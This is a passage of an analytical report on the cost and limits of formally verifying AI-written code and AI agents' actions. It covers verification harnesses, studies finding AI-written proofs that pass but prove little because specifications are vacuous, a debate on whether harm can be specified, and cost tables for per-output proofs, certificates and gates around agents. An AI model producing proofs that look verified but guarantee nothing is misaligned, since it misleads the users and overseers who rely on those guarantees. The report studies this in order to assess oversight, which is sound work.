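They built a small example in which a program opens a stream of data, reads it in chunks and closes it. The library should limit each read to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits each read to the total length of the stream. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. The two limits are the same at the start of the stream, so the test never crashes, and a prover can establish this for every input up to 64 megabytes. But if another program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the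 end.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test called a verification harness. It treats its input as a list of instructions to open, read or close, and skips any that would break the library's rules. A proof that this harness never crashes covers every program that uses the library correctly. They had AI agents write such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the fuzz tests call 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs, and the new harnesses call 89.3%. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figures are 6.5% and 100%.

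These percentages are the share of functions that appear in a test, so they don't show how many of the libraries have bugs. The library in the example is invented. Lim and colleagues report finding new bugs when they used their harnesses for ordinary testing, but they don't say how many.

People inspected each harness and did not have to rewrite any, which suggests σ is modest for a library of moderate size. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and mbedTLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large. They have not proved any of the new theorems. A prover can follow one short sequence of calls for the fuzz test, but for the new harness it needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls, for instance that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. A better specification can therefore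 make the proof search more expensive.

### Requirements that someone must write

A program that calculates a morphine dose may not replace an earlier one, so somebody has to write down what the right dose is. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains AI models to write specifications, describes the expertise and effort this takes as a fundamental barrier to verifying code on a large scale. An operator could cut the cost by having the AI system write the specification along with the code and the proof, but if the specification is too weak, the operator will have paid for a valid proof that shows almost nothing about the code.

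Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail, which they call surfaces:

- **Surface A:** the verifier rejects the proof.
- **Surface B:** the verifier accepts the proof, but the theorem never refers to the specification.
- **Surface C:** the theorem refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't say what the user wanted.

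Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a list. In a surface B failure, the specification defines "largest" correctly, but nothing requires the code to meet that definition. In a surface C failure, the code is required to meet a rule called MaxCorrect, but the rule requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this rule, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

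To measure the second kind of failure, Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another group's 2025 system, which writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs written for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a guarantee that referred to a rule in the specification, and the figures for two other sets of exercises were 2.7% and 2.3%.

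The 98% figure doesn't show how many proofs were empty, because a guarantee written directly into the code, such as "the result is twice x", is meaningful but fails this test. A more informative figure is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no guarantee about their results. The example program in the system's instructions had none either. It listed expected answers for a few inputs, which Dafny assumes to be right without proving them, and the model seems to have copied this form. Most of the programs were good, and 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs gave little reason to trust them.

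Vempaty and colleagues built their system to reject any program whose guarantees don't refer to the specification. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second. Some fully verified programs still failed tests the system had not been given: 124 out of 1,080 (11.5%) on one set of Rust exercises and 229 out of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Possible causes include faulty specifications, errors in the tests, and errors in the conversion to Rust.

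Vempaty and colleagues also directly examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were both verified and passed the tests. They ran each specification on right and wrong answers to see whether it could tell them apart, and compared its conditions on the inputs with the correct ones. Only 535 specifications (41%) passed, so most of these programs appeared correct but had faulty specifications.

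A specification can also hold merely because its premise is never true. Engineers who check hardware designs call this vacuity, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces methods for detecting it back to 2001. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from another group's benchmark, in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable.

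Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that specifications need expert attention. But the studies they cite come from other groups. In one, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Some of these faults take little work to detect. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, that looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics but had contradictory assumptions. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with an arbitrary placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. Djinnlang's rule that a specification must allow exactly one result would exclude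 MaxCorrect, but not a specification that allows only a wrong result.

No automatic check of this kind can show that the specification matches what the user had in mind. *FCP* (2026), which presents a way to check AI-written specifications against the original requests, mentions projects in which the user approves example tests or answers clarifying questions. Approving tests or answering questions is easier than reading formal logic, but it still takes some of the user's time on every task.

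The time a person spends confirming a specification can cost more than the proof. If someone who earns $52 an hour needs ten minutes, that time costs $8.67, while GPT-6 Astra's small programs in *Djinnlang* cost an average of $5.40 each, proof included. Making the program and proof ten times cheaper would lower the total only from $14.07 to $9.21. Spread over 1,000 runs, the $14.07 comes to about 1.4 cents per run, so the cost of confirming the specification matters most for outputs that people use once.

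### Whether anyone can specify harm

A pharmacologist could write the rule for a morphine dose, given enough time. But some critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone could specify the dangers that worry people most. Andrew Dickson argues in *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* that proving a DNA-synthesis machine safe would require a full definition of harm. A DNA sequence might be the genome of a new virus, or somebody might insert it into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's exact effects on a person would require simulating the whole body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

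Misinformation seems like an even harder case to Dickson. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and an authentic photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. He accepts that AI systems will help find proofs, but he sees much less evidence that they will help with the modelling and specification that come first.

One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one, which included machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification for such a machine can be a list of dangerous sequences. The list would be fairly easy to write and every order could be checked against it, but the check would miss any dangerous sequence not on it.

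Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He adds that biologists do not know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, so proving that a new sequence is harmless is far beyond present science.

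Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be correct but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee even if it can't predict the exact temperature. Similarly, she says one could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in, without simulating a body. This would also block some useful gene therapies. She thinks specifications can also be cautious, describing which situations to avoid in one setting without defining everything that people value.

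Part of this dispute is about cost. Ammann recommends the approach for settings that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids. Writing the specification for a grid would be expensive, but she expects developers to reuse specifications and world models from one AI system to the next. A grid's developers could also reuse them for every output. If the specification and model cost $5 million and a controller issued one command a second for ten years, they would cost 1.6 cents per command. Hatfield-Dodds predicts that explicitly programmed, verified tools will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so an operator would lose performance even if proofs were free.

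If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the virus proposal would require 90,000 comparisons for each new sequence, and the price would depend on computing. The proposal's feasibility depends on whether anyone can predict reliably that two proteins will not interact, and on whether a rule about viruses entering cells covers enough of what people mean by harm. The rule doesn't address Dickson's example of a sequence that somebody inserts with CRISPR.

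Misinformation raises only a question of feasibility, because nobody can state the requirement to be proved. Ammann agrees with the critics that formally specifying safety for a chatbot is intractable, and she does not recommend the approach for one. The rest of her reply did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds. He complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to the dangers of AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He added that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet.

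## What past figures can say about the cost of guaranteed-safe AI

Without a demonstration project like the one Hatfield-Dodds would love to see, anyone estimating the cost of guaranteed-safe AI has to extrapolate from older work. The usual figures are run-time slowdown, person-years, lines of proof per line of code and, since 2025, dollars per machine-found proof. Each covers only part of the cost formulas, and some lead to overestimates and others to underestimates.

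### What each figure measures

Run-time slowdown corresponds most closely to c, the cost of running a check or a gate. A slowdown of a few percent may be a fair guide to the running cost of a gate, but it omits nearly all of the cost if every output needs its own proof.

The slowdown can be much larger when a machine chooses the code. In *Djinnlang*, Claude Fable 5.1's final Sudoku solver cost $77 more to produce than GPT-6 Astra's and was 47.7 seconds faster on a set of hard puzzles. At 5 cents per processor-hour, that saves less than a tenth of a cent per run, so the faster solver pays for itself only after about 116,000 runs of the set. For an output that people use once, the slower program is the better choice unless somebody is waiting for the answer.

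Person-year figures, such as 20.5 for seL4 and three for CompCert, help estimate F, the cost of proving a fixed program, and G, the cost of proving a gate. They overstate the cost of proving one AI output, because most outputs are much smaller than a kernel and AI systems cost less than engineers, but they understate the total for a system that needs a new proof each time. Unlike most prices for machine-found proofs, they include the work of writing specifications.

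The number of lines of proof per line of code is a poor guide to cost. In the first versions of the three *Djinnlang* programs, Fable 5.1 wrote 3.9 lines of proof per line of code and GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.8, but their costs differed by a factor of 22. The cost of each line of proof has also fallen, from about $14 for seL4, at its team's rate of pay, to 9 cents for Fable 5.1 and 2 cents for GPT-6 Astra.

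The price of a machine-found proof is the most direct evidence about a·s, the cost of searching, but it is usually too low for a real operator's outputs. Researchers mostly choose short problems, and a 50% success rate doesn't force them to turn away customers. On the other hand, prices are falling, so last year's figure may be too high for the same proof today.

| Past figure | What it measures | Term it informs | Likely error for AI outputs |
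|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time slowdown (a few percent) | Extra time per run | c | Far too low for a proof per output, roughly right for a gate |
| Person-years (20.5 for seL4) | Human work on one specification and proof | F and G | Too high for one output, too low for the total |
| Lines of proof per line of code (23 for seL4) | Length of the proof | s, loosely | Could be either |
| Dollars per machine-found proof (0.6 cents to $1,950) | Computing for the search, sometimes with the code | a·s | Usually too low |
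| Time to check a certificate (0.1 seconds per compiled function) | Computing for the check | c | Roughly right for similar certificates, too low for long ones |

### A yearly bill for 1,000 agents

Each agent in Hickey's project saved about 57 changes a day while he was metering them. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agents all year would save about 20 million changes. That is probably high for an ordinary company, because Hickey's agents worked almost without a break and saved their work often.

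The 1,000 is an invented number, but the costs of proofs and certificates are proportional to it, so they are easy to rescale. Real fleets could be far larger. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an article on how the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

For single actions, suppose each of the 1,000 agents acts once every ten seconds. Together they take 8.6 million actions a day, or 3.15 billion a year. AWS already runs more than a hundred times as many solver calls each day, so automatic checks can handle this volume.

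The remaining assumptions depend on the design:

- **A new proof for every output.** A proof of a software change costs $5.40, GPT-6 Astra's average for a small program in *Djinnlang*, code included. An engineer on $52 an hour spends ten minutes confirming the specification, which costs $8.67. A proof about an action takes 3,350 tokens, as PC³ needed for its file-access program. At $10 per million, the output price that *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, that is 3.35 cents. Nobody writes a specification for each action, because one policy covers them all.
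- **A certificate checked for every output.** The agent writes 2,000 extra tokens of evidence for a software change and 200 for an action, at the same price. The check takes 30 seconds of processor time for a change and 0.2 seconds for an action, at 5 cents per hour. Building and proving the checker takes three person-years, as CompCert did, or $417,000 at the seL4 team's rate of pay.
- **A gate proved once.** The proof costs as much as seL4's, $2.85 million, and the company pays all of it in the first year. It adds 50 tools a year at $34 each. The gate's check takes a thousandth of a second.

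| Design | 20 million software changes | 3.15 billion actions | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proof for every output | $281 million | $106 million | The output meets its own specification or, for an action, the policy |
| Certificate checked for every output | $0.8 million | $6.7 million | The output meets a requirement for which a checker exists |
| Gate proved once | $2.9 million | $2.9 million | The agent stays within a fixed policy |

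The last column matters as much as the prices. For released software, the gate limits what an agent may do while it writes a program but provides no evidence that the program is correct. The certificate is cheap because the estimate assumes a task like translation. Only the $281 million pays for evidence that a new program does what somebody asked for, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether ten minutes is long enough to catch a bad specification.

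If people run each changed program a million times, the $281 million comes to only 0.0014 cents per run. But spending ten minutes reading the specification for each of 20 million changes would take 3.3 million hours, or about 1,700 people working full time. A company with 1,000 agents may not want to employ that many people to read specifications.

For actions, delay is a bigger obstacle than money. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, a 3,350-token proof takes about 34 seconds. An agent that used to act every 10 seconds would then act every 44 seconds, and would need more than four days to do what it used to do in one. A 200-token certificate adds two seconds, and the gate adds almost nothing. The $106 million pays for proofs of a simple rule about folders, which a gate could enforce for $2.9 million.

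### Which assumption moves the result most

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the estimate for a new proof of every software change.

| Assumption | Starting value | New value | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $281 million |
| Time to confirm a specification | 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes | $134 million |
| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | $2.8 billion |
| Which AI system writes the proof | GPT-6 Astra, $5.40 | Claude Fable 5.1, $120 | $2.6 billion |
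| Size of what the agent must prove | Small program, $5.40 | *Djinnlang*'s translator, $1,950 | $39 billion |
| Share of changes that need a proof | All | 1 in 100 | $2.8 million |

The cost depends most on the size of the thing to be proved. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Proving all the changes costs less than 1% of that amount if they resemble small exercises. If each change needs as much work as the translator, proving the changes from 1,000 agents costs nearly the full amount, and a laboratory probably runs far more than 1,000.

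The $5.40 could also be too high. Many changes touch a single function, as do the proof tasks that Yang and colleagues collected. Rereading the code for an average one of those tasks 50 times takes about 470,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, that costs 94 cents if the provider charges full price for every reading and 9 cents if it charges the lower rate for stored text. The agent's reasoning would add to this.

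Of these assumptions, a company can most easily control the share of changes that need a proof, if it has a filter that identifies the dangerous ones. Proving one change in a hundred costs about as much as the gate.

The price of one proof has the same effect on the cost of proving actions. At 0.6 cents, the average for a contest theorem in *VERITAS*, the yearly cost is $19 million, and at $5.40 it is $17 billion. The gate's cost depends much more on upkeep. If each of the 50 new tools took a person-year of work instead of $34, the gate would cost $9.8 million in its first year and about $7 million in each later year.

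### Whether falling prices rescue the proof for every output

AI is getting cheaper to use, but estimates of the rate differ because they measure different prices. Suppose a task takes a million tokens at $10 per million. A year later, tokens cost $6 per million, and a newer model uses three million of them for the same task. The price per token has fallen by 40%, but the cost of the task has risen from $10 to $18.

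Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices to measure the price per token from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. The price of models of equal ability fell about 40% a year, because new models entered the market at about the same price as the weaker ones they replaced. Half of that fall happened in two months, and none of it happened from January to July 2026.

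Zhu could not tell whether finished tasks became cheaper. One series shows the cost per task rising, another shows it falling, and every margin of error includes zero. Zhu measured the token counts behind these series only once, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all the earlier months. The November version of the paper withdraws a result about the price per task that appeared in the August 2026 version.

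Other researchers measured the cost of reaching a given test score, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that running the newest models on the same tests costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, this decline slows from 66% a quarter for a newly reached score to 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) after two years.

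Applied to the $281 million, the three rates give these results after one year:

| Price trend | Proofs | People's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $108 million | $173 million | $281 million |
| Zhu, 40% fall per token | $65 million | $173 million | $238 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 5- to 10-fold fall per test | $11–22 million | $173 million | $184–195 million |
| Roodman, 13-fold fall per test | $8 million | $173 million | $182 million |

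Even if proofs were free, 62% of the total cost would remain. Cheaper proofs help far more with actions, which need no separate specifications, but the delay remains unless the model also writes faster or needs fewer tokens.

The price of proving the same 100-line invoice program should fall with the trend, since the task stays fixed. But companies will probably ask better AI systems for larger programs, and the proofs will have to cover them. Prices would have to fall by a factor of 361 for the translator's $1,950 proof to cost $5.40. That would take about two and a half years if prices fell tenfold each year, and more than eleven years at Zhu's rate.

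The number of outputs may grow as well. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing increases about fourfold each year, from $433 million in 2023. That includes training models, so it is an imperfect measure of use, but total spending has clearly not fallen with the price of a given ability. If proofs became five times cheaper while the number of outputs quadrupled, the cost of proving them all would fall by only a fifth, and the cost of people's time would quadruple.

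Companies' costs also depend on which models they choose. According to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Over the summer, the share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% to 45%, so part of the saving may come from using weaker models. An operator who needs a proof for every output may not be able to save money this way, since a weaker model can leave more outputs unproved.

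### The price of patching open-source software

Few published estimates cover anything on this scale. The nearest is a rough calculation, posted on a discussion forum, of the cost of having AI systems find and fix most of the security flaws in open-source software. Its median is $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. A few very expensive scenarios raise the mean to about $140 billion.

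The calculation leaves out human supervisors and reviewers, the kind of cost that makes up most of the $281 million. A proof also rules out a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch removes one flaw that somebody has found. At $2,800 per entry point, the higher of the earlier estimates for Anthropic and Theorem's proofs, $1.9 billion would pay for proofs of about 680,000 entry points, compared with the 239 they proved. The true number could be several times lower, because that estimate leaves out the cost of the text that the agents read.

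Most of this money would be a one-time cost. Spread over a billion devices, $1.9 billion is $1.90 each, although new code would need further work. The 1,000-agent estimate is $281 million a year, so within seven years the company would spend more than the forum's median on its own software.

*Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank IFP, calls for a similar sum, $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for groups that secure open-source code and $1 billion for companies and non-profits that build tools for defenders. But IFP chose these amounts partly to attract talent and attention, rather than by adding up the cost of the work, so the match with the forum estimate is probably a coincidence. The proposal also calls for AI companies to give defenders at least $1 billion a year of free or cheap AI use for five years.

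OpenAI already runs a smaller effort, giving security researchers and the maintainers of projects such as cURL, Python and Go access to its models and credits to run them. If it published how many credits participants use for each accepted fix, others could replace some of the guesses in the forum calculation.

### Competing with developers who do not verify

A company that pays for verification may have to compete with one that doesn't. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best AI systems cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks near the limit of their ability, which they complete about half the time. If proofs cost ten times as much as the work, the total would be 33% of the human price. The company could still easily undercut people, but a rival without proofs would charge a fraction of its price. The AI system would lose its cost advantage over people only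 at a burden ratio of about 32.

The size of the disadvantage also depends on which AI system does the work. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, puts the cost of one task at $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model. Suppose a task takes 50 actions, and each action costs what it does in the estimate for 1,000 agents:

| Design | Added cost per task | On top of GPT-6 Astra's $8.46 | On top of GLM's 5.5 cents |
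|---|---|---|---|
| New proof for every action | $1.68 | 20% | 3,000% |
| Certificate checked for every action | 10 cents | 1.2% | 180% |
| Gate proved once | 4.5 cents | 0.5% | 80% |

A company selling expensive, careful work could afford any of these. One selling cheap work could not afford a proof for every action, and even a gate would nearly double its costs unless it spread the cost of the gate over many more actions.

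Proofs and certificates cost the same per action for a large company and a small one, but the gate costs less per action when a company spreads it over more of them. At 3.15 billion actions a year, the gate costs 0.09 cents each. A new company with a million actions would pay $2.85 each, far more than a proof. Developers could instead share one open-source gate, as seL4's users share a kernel, and each would then pay little more than the upkeep of their own tools. They would have to agree on a policy, and a rival could use the gate without paying for the proof, as with any shared library.

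Customers might pay more for proved outputs where mistakes are expensive, as in blockchain code. Elsewhere, proofs impose what Dalrymple and colleagues call a safety tax, and a developer who is alone in providing them loses business to those who do not. A rule requiring proofs would remove that disadvantage among the developers it covered, but they could still lose business to developers in countries without the rule. It would also not shorten the delay that users experience.

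Proving a gate puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage than proving every output, so competition will tend to favour the gate even for tasks where it cannot enforce the property that matters. For example, a company could prove a gate around its coding agents and advertise the software they write as coming from a verified system. Customers would have to read the gate's policy to find out that nobody had proved anything about the software itself.
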